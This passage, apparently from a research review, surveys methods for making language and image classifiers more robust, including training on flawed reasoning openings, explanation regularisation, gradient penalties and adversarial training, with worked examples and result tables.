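Fixed errors worked well here but poorly in the maths experiments. One likely reason is that recovery was already common in the safety task, so most groups of attempts included some successes to learn from. Peng and colleagues applied flawed openings only to safety and refusal prompts, and they leave open how to choose useful flaws for maths, where many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or wrong answer.

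### A habit of checking, or resistance to planted faults?

The models seem to learn something broader than resistance to the exact faults in training, but narrower than a general habit of checking. The best evidence that they learn more than the exact faults comes from tests that changed the question instead of the reasoning. Li and colleagues never altered questions in training, but after it their models lost much less accuracy when the wording of GSM8K questions changed. DeepScaleR's score on the altered questions rose from 39% to 67%, and the gap between that and its clean accuracy shrank from 29 points to 5. The gap shrank from 25 points to 6 for R1-Distill-Qwen and from 31 to 4 for Qwen3 8B.

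These figures need some caution. Before training, DeepScaleR scored 26% on altered versions of the problems it reliably solved, and it is hard to explain why this is lower than its 39% on all problems. Li and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on intact solutions for the same length of time, so some of the gain could come from extra practice at maths.

Transfer to other subjects was weaker. Qwen3 4B's score for finding mistakes in computer programs rose from 5% to 30%, about half the level it reached in maths. The models also remained poor at correcting themselves. When shown their own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and asked to revise them, they corrected 6–11%, up from 0–4%. Many of these problems may have been too hard for the models, which had just failed them, but models with a strong habit of checking should have caught more of their slips.

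A model can also resist a bad suggestion without checking it. If it ignored all the reasoning it was given, it would pass every test with planted errors but lose any benefit from help. Untrained reasoning models sometimes ignore good help. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three of them correct solutions to competition maths problems, and the models often carried on reasoning and reached a wrong answer. The models trained by Li and colleagues probably do better, since they appear to benefit from the correct opening and can often locate mistakes.

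Letting a model reason for longer does not seem to be a substitute for this training. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 8B and 14B could reason for longer on competition maths, perturbations reduced their performance by a larger proportion. Romanou and colleagues instead found a slight benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

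A direct test of whether a model checks reasoning would give it an unlabelled mix of correct and corrupted partial solutions, including kinds of error that were absent from training. A model that checks should keep the correct steps, reject the false ones and do equally well when the mistakes are its own.

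## What is explanation regularisation, and why does it sometimes help?

Explanation regularisation penalises a model when the words it is measured as relying on differ from those a person would rely on. It has made some small models more accurate on unfamiliar text without changing their architecture or size. The usual explanation, that the models learn to rely on the same words as people, is doubtful because a model can satisfy the penalty without changing what it relies on, and in one set of experiments randomly chosen words worked as well as those chosen by people.

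### Right answers and right reasons

Researchers had used people's marked-up reasons to train simpler classifiers since at least 2007. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a version for neural networks. They were worried about models like one from 2015 for pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the hospital records, but only because they had received better care.

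Their method needs someone to mark the parts of each input that should not matter. During training, the program computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each part, which shows how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. The loss is

loss = error on the answers + *λ*₁ × sum of squared gradients on the marked parts + *λ*₂ × sum of squared parameters

The middle term is new, and the last is ordinary weight decay. Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on irrelevant parts instead of rewarding reliance on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant part's gradient should be.

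Ross and colleagues' best-known test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. A network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% on the decoy test. When the penalty covered the squares, the same network did as well on the decoy test as it had on ordinary digits, so neither its size nor its architecture had forced it to use the shortcut. But the researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark.

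Choosing *λ*₁ is difficult because developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data. If that data comes from the same source, it contains the same shortcut, so this method favours having no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a far larger value made the network no better than chance.

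The method doesn't always need many annotations. In a set of small coloured images that two different rules could classify, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made the network switch rules. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training batch included some. Ross and colleagues also tried using no annotations, by training a network, marking whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and training a new one. On Decoy MNIST, one repeat was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

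### The penalty for text

With text, people usually mark the words that justify a label, called a human rationale, instead of the words that should not matter. The loss is then

loss = task loss + *λ* × mismatch between attribution and human rationale

An attribution gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the model's output, according to some method of measuring it.

Suppose a model has learned a shortcut from training data in which positive reviews tend to say "film" and negative ones "movie". In the five-word review "A truly wonderful little film", a person marks "truly" and "wonderful" as the reasons for the label "positive". The program scales these marks so that they add up to 1, as the model's scores do.

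| | A | truly | wonderful | little | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The mismatch is the average difference, 1.4 ÷ 5 = 0.28. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 82%, the task loss is −ln(0.82), or 0.20, and with *λ* = 1 the total loss is 0.48. Ordinary training would only make the model more confident, but the penalty also rewards moving the attribution from "film" to "truly" and "wonderful". That should help with restaurant reviews, where "film" is no use.

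Another way to measure the mismatch is to square the differences, which penalises large ones more heavily. A looser measure, order loss, requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one.

### How to score a word

The result also depends on the attribution method. Three are common in this work.

**Attention** uses the weights that the model's last layer gives to each word, usually averaged over its attention heads. The model already computes these weights, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but they describe only one layer.

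**Input-times-gradient** multiplies each number in a word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that number, then adds up the products. It needs one extra backward pass through the network. It can miss an important word if the output has levelled off. Suppose a score equals an input *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though setting *x* to zero would lower the score by 1.

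**Integrated gradients** avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how far the score would fall. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. The method is slower because it needs the gradient at many points.

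### Early gains on unfamiliar text

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) was the main early study of whether the penalty helps on out-of-distribution tests, whose data comes from a different source than the training data or was made in a different way. The researchers trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on short film reviews (SST) and on sentence pairs with human rationales (e-SNLI). The sentence pairs are for natural language inference, which HANS also tests.

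They tried 18 combinations of three attribution methods and six measures of mismatch, training each combination three times. The attribution methods were attention, input-times-gradient and UNIREX, which trains a model to produce the scores. The table shows some results on familiar data (SST and e-SNLI) and unfamiliar data (Yelp business reviews, long film reviews and MNLI). The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give F1, which penalises both missing a label and applying it wrongly.

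| Training | SST | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, average difference | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, average difference | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

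None of the 18 combinations produced a statistically significant gain on familiar data, but many did on unfamiliar data. The best combination on MNLI raised F1 from 46.15 to 55.26. As the best of 18 results, this probably overstates the benefit, but five of the six combinations with input-times-gradient gained at least 6 points. Even the best score is far below the 84% accuracy that BERT reaches when trained on MNLI itself.

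The results depend heavily on the settings. Order loss with input-times-gradient gave the best result on MNLI but made the model worse on both sets of unfamiliar reviews in the table. UNIREX often hurt performance, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues did not train its scores to reflect what the model was doing.

They also used contrast sets, in which people edit a text so that the correct answer changes. A model gets credit only if it answers the original and all the edited versions correctly. On film reviews, the best combination raised this score from 73.9% to 81.8%, while on sentence pairs no combination raised it by more than 2.5 points. In short artificial tests of specific skills, including coping with typos, input-times-gradient lowered the average failure rate, attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX raised the failure rate.

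### Importance scores from a larger model

Human rationales take time to collect, so *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) replaces them with automatic scores. The model being trained is RoBERTa-Base, and the task is to classify users' requests, such as questions to a bank. The target scores combine three sources:

- Integrated gradients from an ordinarily trained model of the same family.
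- LIME, which hides words from a larger model, here Llama 3 8B, and estimates how much each one affects its answer.
- CAP, the paper's own method, which also hides words but first gives Llama the task instructions and the full list of labels.

The list of labels is meant to draw attention to words that separate similar classes. For example, "check" distinguishes a request to check an alarm from a request to set one, whereas "alarm" does not. RoBERTa then learns to classify the requests while matching its integrated gradients to the combined scores.

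For the adversarial tests, GPT-4o altered each request by adding keywords from a wrong class or by replacing keywords from the right class with them. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on clean requests, then on altered ones.

| Data set and amount of training data | Ordinary training | Hybrid scores |
|---|---|---|
| HWU64, five examples per class | 75.6 / 62.4 | 79.1 / 70.6 |
| Banking77, five examples per class | 74.0 / 53.8 | 78.6 / 58.1 |
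| Clinc150, five examples per class | 88.0 / 71.7 | 89.7 / 74.7 |
| Banking77, all examples | 92.6 / 70.3 | 93.5 / 85.0 |

The gap between clean and altered requests shrank from 22 points to 9 with all the Banking77 data, but did not shrink with five examples per class.

However, the test may favour the method. CAP supplied the keywords for the attack, so the altered requests target the distinctions that the training emphasised. Replacing "check" with "set" can also change what the user is asking for, which makes the original label wrong. The attack did not search for the changes most likely to fool each model, so the results are weak evidence about worst-case failures.

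### Does the model use the marked words?

These studies show that the penalty can help, but they don't show that it works by changing which words the model relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by training a model with a penalty based on one attribution method, then measuring it with others. If the model relied more on the marked words, the other methods should show it too.

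They trained a version of BigBird on SST, with 15 runs per setting. The table shows how well each attribution agreed with the human rationales. The score is the percentage probability that a randomly chosen word marked in the rationale ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random ranking would score 50. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, while ALTI and DecompX also trace how other parts of the transformer pass information on.

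| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Penalty on attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| DecompX with the classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Applying the penalty to last-layer attention raised its agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. Of the other five measures, only ALTI moved by more than half a point. Yet the model did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews: average F1 across four collections rose from 90.1 to 91.0. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would have concluded that the model did better because its reasons had improved.

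Ferreira and colleagues then required the mismatch to be almost as low as it could go and minimised classification error within that limit, instead of trading the two losses off against each other. When they applied the limit to attention rollout, all six measures rose, which is good evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. But average F1 on the unfamiliar reviews fell to 88.1, and F1 on SST's own test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. A similar limit on input-times-gradient lowered the average on unfamiliar reviews to 82.0.

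This may be because the rationales leave out useful words. The SST rationales come from a rule applied to people's ratings of individual phrases, not from people explaining a label. A word like "but" may help show which half of a sentence matters even if it expresses no sentiment by itself. A model restricted to the marked words loses that information.

Agreement with human rationales also did not help in choosing a model, because across training runs neither it nor accuracy on SST predicted accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. However, the study tested only one pretrained model on one task, and that task was not natural language inference, where Joshi and colleagues found their largest gain.

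### How a model can satisfy the penalty without changing its reasons

Earlier layers mix information between positions, so by the last layer a word's position holds information about other words too. Suppose that in an early layer, the position of "wonderful" takes 10% of its content from "wonderful" and 90% from "film". If the last layer gives all its attention to that position, the attention attribution is 1 for "wonderful" and 0 for "film". Rollout multiplies the weights along each route, which gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for "wonderful" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for "film". The last layer attends to a word a person might mark, but the model is still using the shortcut, "film".

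Something like this probably happened in the experiments, because the attention penalty changed agreement with human rationales only in the top layer. Changing one layer's attention is a small adjustment, while removing a useful shortcut would mean changing many layers and might raise the task loss. If both reduce the penalty equally, nothing in training favours the harder solution.

Gradient penalties have a different weakness, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) describe in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They only make the model insensitive to tiny changes around each training example. Suppose *b* is 1 if the word "film" is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model adds 3*b*² − 2*b*³ to its score for "positive". The gradient is 6*b*(1 − *b*), which is zero at both 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore zero for every training example, although adding "film" still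 raises the score by 1.

Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a small network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. The network ignored the irrelevant input near every training point, but its decision boundary curved between those points, so larger changes to that input could still alter the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but smoothing a model that much can also reduce its accuracy. They instead propose perturbing the irrelevant parts of the input during training, which brings the method close to adversarial training.

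### What else could produce the gains

The most revealing control comes from work on models that answer questions about pictures. These models often learn which answers are common for each type of question and barely use the picture. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. In the test, VQA-CPv2, the common answers for each type of question differ from those in training.

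| Regions used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Without either method, the model scored 40.1%. Both methods improved on that, but the relevance of the regions made no difference. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On a similar test in which the common answers had not changed, using the relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to about 61%. The penalty seems to have helped by making the model worse at learning the usual answers, which is useful only when those answers change.

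Shrestha and colleagues confirmed this with a much cruder method. Alongside normal training, they trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the examples. The model reached 48.9% test accuracy without any information about where to look.

The text studies include only a weaker version of this control. Joshi and colleagues replaced the rationales for individual reviews with general lists of sentiment words, and accuracy on unfamiliar reviews was about the same, so carefully marking each sentence was evidently unnecessary. But sentiment words are still sensible reasons, so this doesn't show that random words would work.

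Some of the gains may come from avoiding unlucky training runs. Ordinary training can produce very different models from the same data, as the HANS scores of 100 BERT models showed earlier. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the average improvement came from having fewer runs that did badly on unfamiliar reviews. With the penalty on attention, the standard deviation of F1 on long film reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Average F1 on unfamiliar reviews also rose from 90.1 to 90.9 with an ordinary penalty on attention rollout, without the strict limit. That penalty hardly changed any of the attributions, so better reasons are unlikely to explain the gain.

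Extra knowledge from Llama could explain part of the improvement in the work on hybrid scores, but integrated gradients from an ordinarily trained model also helped when they were the only target. With all the Banking77 data, they raised accuracy on altered requests from 70.3% to 77.9%, about half the gain from the full method. These scores contain no information from people or a larger model about which words matter. Training a new model to match them may simply make it less likely to fit accidental patterns, much as the random regions did.

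The gains are also less dependable than the early results suggested. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, guided the last layer's attention in four models with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six tasks. Average F1 rose on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, about as many as would rise by chance if guiding attention had no effect.

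Some of BERT's gains look real. In recognising arguments, its F1 rose by 14% on new topics and 1% on familiar ones, while none of the other models improved reliably. Kamp and colleagues did not find that the penalty made predictions more consistent between runs, so avoiding unlucky runs may not generally explain the gains. They also found that rationales don't help more when a model can classify the text from the marked words alone.

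If random targets work as well as rationales for text, developers could skip collecting rationales. The gains would still count against the claims that brittleness comes from model size or architecture, but they would not show that the models had learned to use better evidence.

### Do newer methods answer the objection?

Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning* that we can expect more human-looking explanations to improve accuracy only if they also reflect what the model does. They say it is still unclear whether the penalties change the evidence that models use.

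Changing the input tests a model's behaviour more directly. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that many attribution methods are poor guides to a model's behaviour, so it uses extra test images that follow the intended rule but look different from the training images. The random squares in Decoy MNIST served a similar purpose. For the film reviews, a researcher could replace "film" with "movie" and count how many answers change.

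*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the penalty for image classifiers. The program divides a picture into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the model's answer when only those regions are visible and undermines it when they are hidden. If the most influential region lies outside the object that a person has outlined, the penalty reduces that region's influence. A second term penalises other regions outside the object that add support for the answer. This penalty would be harder to satisfy by rearranging one layer, because it depends on the model's final output for altered pictures.

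Chen and colleagues also ran two of the checks that earlier work often lacked. They measured the trained models with attribution methods that were not in the penalty, and agreement with the outlined objects improved in five of six comparisons. In the sixth it fell slightly. They also trained models that received the same outlines but used them only to blank out or replace the backgrounds of training pictures. Averaging the reported accuracies over three models and two data sets gives:

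- Ordinary fine-tuning: 64.2%
- Replacing the background with another picture's: 67.3%
- Blanking out the background: 67.6%
- The attribution penalty: 68.6%

The penalty gave the largest average gain, but blanking out the background gave more than three quarters of it. Knowing which parts of the picture to ignore seems to matter more than penalising the model's attributions.

The effect on robustness was mixed. In a single run with random noise added to the pictures, the penalty raised a ResNet classifier's accuracy from 12% to 46%. For CLIP, another image model, accuracy on noisy pictures rose from 60.0% to 61.6%, but the gap between clean and noisy accuracy grew from 0.8 to 3.9 points. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a language-model agent that taps buttons on phone screens, and its success rate rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, again in a single run. Those percentages match 55 and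 58 successes out of 65, so the difference may be only three taps.

This answers the objection better than earlier methods did, but only partially. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between attributions and outlines does not prove that the model relies on the outlined object. The approach may also be harder to apply to text, because hiding words often leaves an ungrammatical fragment unlike anything in the training data.

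Much recent work on text still guides the model's attention. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a classifier's attention to match the words that people marked as offensive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) tests that method and a related one, and describes attention as a practical and widely used stand-in for a model's explanations. If the penalty covers only one layer's attention, the model may still be able to use unmarked words through the layers below, as in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues.

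*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) returns to the original idea of penalising specific misleading inputs. It flags words that seem to be shortcuts and adds the average of their squared attributions to the loss. An optional term trains the model to represent a sentence and an altered version of it similarly, but the version without this term did best on the hardest transfers to new kinds of review. Penalising a few suspect words leaves the model free to use all the others, so it may avoid the loss of accuracy that Ferreira and colleagues found when they made a model keep to the marked words. However, the method requires a person or program to identify the shortcut first.

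## Do adversarial training and explanation regularisation work better together?

The two methods sometimes work better together, but human explanations are rarely the reason. In text models, adding an explanation term to adversarial training has usually raised accuracy under attack by a few points, and human rationales have added almost nothing to that gain. Human annotations have helped much more in image classifiers with a known shortcut. The studies so far cover models that choose a label or find an answer in a passage, not small models that generate their answers.

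### How a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a distance *ε* of each training example. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input *x*, a small change *δ* gives

*ℓ*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *ℓ*(*x*) + *g* · *δ*

where *g* · *δ* means multiplying each part of the gradient by the matching part of the change and adding up the results. For a change of a given length, this sum is largest when *δ* points in the same direction as *g*, and it then equals the length of *δ* times the length of *g*. An attacker will use the full distance *ε*, so

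worst loss within *ε* ≈ *ℓ*(*x*) + *ε*‖*g*‖

Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and *ε* is 0.1. The gradient's length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The change that does this is (0.06, 0.08), since 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.05. A different limit on the attack requires a different measure of the gradient's size. If the attacker may change each input separately by up to 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07.

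A developer can therefore skip the search and penalise large gradients instead. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the penalty this way. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a version that squares the gradient's length and found that it made networks more robust to adversarial examples built to fool other models.

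The two methods can give very similar results. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, some with a gradient penalty and some with adversarial training. At a given level of vulnerability, both kinds had about the same clean accuracy, even when the adversarial training used seven PGD steps. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, which is small enough to suit a first-order approximation.

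The gradient penalty is also a special case of explanation regularisation. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that the penalty on irrelevant inputs described earlier becomes a penalty on the whole gradient if every input is marked as irrelevant. Ross found that combining the whole-gradient penalty with adversarial training could make a classifier of house numbers more robust than either did alone. But the attacks in that comparison took a single gradient step, and the combined defence still failed against examples built to fool a gradient-penalised model.

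### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the loss has a constant slope up to the attacked input. If the slope increases along the way, the loss rises by another ½*hε*², where *h* is the curvature. In the example above, a curvature of 20 would add 0.5 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the true increase would be 0.15, three times the estimate. This is why the robustness guarantee in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) requires both a small gradient and a limit on how quickly the loss can change nearby.

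Text makes this worse. Even a typo replaces whole embeddings, so a small gradient at "card" says little about the loss at "crd".

A penalty on training examples may also fail to carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Adversarial training had the same problem.

### Why human markings do something different

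If a person marks the second input in the example as irrelevant, the penalty applies only to the 0.4. If training then changes the gradient from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.3, 0), small changes to the second input have no effect, and the worst attack on both inputs raises the loss by 0.03 instead of 0.05. But a gradient of (0.6, 0) also incurs no penalty, and the worst attack then raises the loss by 0.06. Similarly, a film-review classifier may rely entirely on the relevant word "wonderful", yet an attacker may still fool it by writing "marvellous" instead.

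Adversarial training has the opposite weakness. It reduces sensitivity to whatever the search can change, relevant or not, and does nothing about a shortcut that the search cannot alter, such as the length of a review. So there is a good argument for combining the methods. (It's weaker for penalties on attention, which a model can satisfy without changing its reasons.)

Heo and colleagues combined the two methods on images by running the adversarial search only over the parts that people had marked as irrelevant. They compared this with a gradient penalty on the same parts. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on its worst class or group of images.

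| Task | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits beside a decoy | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| Diseased leaves | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin cancer | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone on the digit images, where a decoy that reveals the label fills half of each picture. Heo and colleagues suggest that adversarial training has difficulty finding the worst change among so many irrelevant pixels, while explanation regularisation also weakens the model's use of the digit itself. Each method makes up for some of the other's failure. On the leaf images, however, adversarial training alone did slightly better than the combination.

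These are strong results for removing a shortcut that someone has already identified. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because the test pictures had altered decoys or backgrounds, or lacked the usual shortcut, and none were made by searching for each model's weak points. Both methods used the human markings, so the table doesn't show how adversarial training performs without them.

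### Giving synonyms the same importance

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, added an explanation term to adversarial training for text because they were worried about models that give the right answer to a text and its altered version for different reasons. In their example, a model calls a film review positive because of the word "clever", but calls the altered review positive because of "cinema". Another review that mentions a cinema could easily fool the model.

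The FLAT method learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word, without using human rationales, and uses the scores to filter the input. When an attack replaces a word with a synonym, the loss includes the difference between the two words' scores, so training pushes the scores closer together. For example, if "wonderful" scores 0.9 and "marvellous" scores 0.5, the difference is 0.4.

Chen and Ji tested four kinds of text classifier, including BERT and DeBERTa, on four tasks and against two attacks that swap in synonyms. The baseline was ordinary adversarial training with the same number of rounds of attack and retraining. Averaging their results over the tasks and attacks gives these accuracies under attack:

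| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| DeBERTa | 21% | 29% | 36% |

FLAT therefore improved on adversarial training alone by about 7 points, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary training. It beat the baseline in all 32 combinations of model, task and attack, by margins of less than 0.1 to 38 points. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy under six attacks not used in training was also 0.8 to 5.1 points higher with FLAT than with ordinary adversarial training.

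Matching the scores seems to matter. In a test on an older recurrent network, accuracy under attack was 12.4% with adversarial training and 17.8% with full FLAT, but only 10.0% with FLAT without the matching term. This doesn't prove that the model relies on better evidence, because the term may just teach it which words are interchangeable, and those are the words a synonym attack swaps.

### Learning to ignore an inserted sentence

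Other attacks keep the original words and insert a misleading sentence. *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied one that copies the question or claim a model has to check, changes its names and numbers, and inserts the result into the passage. For a claim that FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000, the attack inserted a sentence dating a made-up club, "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne", to 1998.

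Their baseline was BERT or RoBERTa trained on the original examples plus an attacked copy of each. They call this adversarial training, but the attack follows fixed rules and never searches for a model's weak points, so it is closer to data augmentation. They compared it with a rationale model, in which an extractor chooses which words to keep and a predictor receives only those words. They trained the extractor either to drop the inserted words and keep everything else, or to keep only the human rationale. The table shows percentage accuracy on attacked passages.

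| Model and data set | Ordinary training | Attacked copies added | Extractor drops inserted words | Extractor keeps human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
| BERT, FEVER | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

When two further tests on SQuAD are included, training the extractor to drop the inserted words added an average of 2.4 points to the baseline. Human rationales did no better than labelling the inserted words. They helped in one case, hurt in another and made almost no difference in the other two, and the averages are practically equal (83.2% and 83.1%).

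Human rationales barely helped when training included no attacked examples. They raised accuracy under attack in two cases and lowered it in two, by at most 2.7 points. The extractor kept 60–92% of the inserted words but only 8–18% of the others. This makes sense because people mark the sentences that bear on the question, and an extractor can learn from this to find relevant-looking text. The attack inserts a sentence that resembles the question, so such an extractor will pick it out.

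Even the 2.4 points may not all come from the explanation term. The extractor and the predictor are separate copies of BERT or RoBERTa, so the rationale model is about twice the size of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effect of the labels that tell the extractor what to keep from that of the extra network by training the two-part model on attacked passages without those labels, but they did not. The method also needs to know which words an attacker inserted, and they tested it on only one kind of attack.

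### Adding a guide map to adversarial training

The most direct attempt to combine the two methods uses images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight sets of photographs. Their method, EGAT, uses PGD to find harmful changes to each picture, then penalises changes in both the model's prediction and a heatmap of the regions that influenced it. A further term makes the heatmap resemble a guide map, which, despite the method's name, is normally a greyscale copy of the picture and not a human explanation.

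On the LabelMe photographs, EGAT kept 55.7% accuracy under attack, while none of the six other methods in the study exceeded 7.3%. But none of those six was standard adversarial training with PGD, so this comparison can't show what the explanations added.

A better comparison removes only the guide-map term. Average accuracy under attack then rises from 56.5% to 58.1%, improving on five of the eight data sets, falling on two and staying the same on one. Removing the adversarial term instead cuts accuracy on LabelMe to 11.3%. Nearly all the robustness evidently comes from the adversarial term, although that term still includes the penalty on changes in the heatmap. The guide map didn't reliably improve the explanations either. If the model relies on the highlighted regions, hiding them should lower its confidence. The guide map made this drop larger on four data sets and smaller on the other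 four.

Human-labelled guide maps did better than greyscale ones on unfamiliar photographs, raising clean accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on one collection and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another. On the first collection, however, keeping the greyscale map and drawing the heatmap with a different method raised accuracy almost as much, to 44.5%. The study does not report accuracy under attack for human-labelled maps.

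### Stable answers with unstable reasons

Chen and Ji found that adversarial training doesn't always make a model's explanations steadier, although it should if it makes the model rely on the right evidence. They used integrated gradients to rank words by importance before and after an attack on BERT's classification of news topics. The rank correlation was 0.39 with ordinary training, 0.25 with adversarial training and 0.45 with FLAT.

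Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, attacked the explanations of rationalisation models, which have the same two parts as the rationale models above. The attack searches for words that change what the extractor selects without changing the prediction. In one beer review, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the selected words obviously wrong. Across five models and five data sets, these attacks often made the extractor select punctuation, the inserted words or other irrelevant text.

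Training extractors on human rationales improved their selections on clean text but did not protect them under attack. In tests with one model on two data sets, adversarial training did not make the selections significantly steadier, and in one case they became less steady. The attacks used in training targeted the answers, so training against attacks on the explanations might work better.

If a model's explanations are unstable, its resistance to attack is poor evidence that it has learned to rely on the right words. Unstable explanations are not brittleness in the sense used here, because the answers stay correct.

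### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment on a small generative model would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, explanation regularisation, and both methods together. Each copy should get the same data and the same amount of computation. A fifth copy should combine both methods but use random words in place of human rationales, since random regions worked as well as relevant ones in the picture-question experiments described earlier.

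The tests should include text from new sources and attacks that were absent from training. Suppose adversarial training alone adds 10 points to robust accuracy and explanation regularisation alone adds 4. If the combination adds 12, it is worth using, but the gains from the two methods overlap. Only a gain of more than 14 would show that each method makes the other more effective. If the version with random words in place of human rationales gains just as much, the human rationales are unnecessary.

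The explanation term is also harder to define for a generative model. A classifier has one output to explain, but a generative model assigns a probability to each token in its answer, and the input words that matter for "ampicillin" may differ from those that matter for the dose. Researchers could begin with questions that have one-word answers, where a single attribution is enough.

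## Can models that write their answers learn robustness from written explanations?

Training on written explanations can make a generative model rely less on shortcuts, but small models usually gain less than large ones and sometimes get worse. It is also hard to show that the explanations work by giving the model better reasons, because irrelevant or scrambled explanations have produced part of the benefit, and small models trained on false reasoning can still learn to answer correctly.

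### Explanations as text to learn

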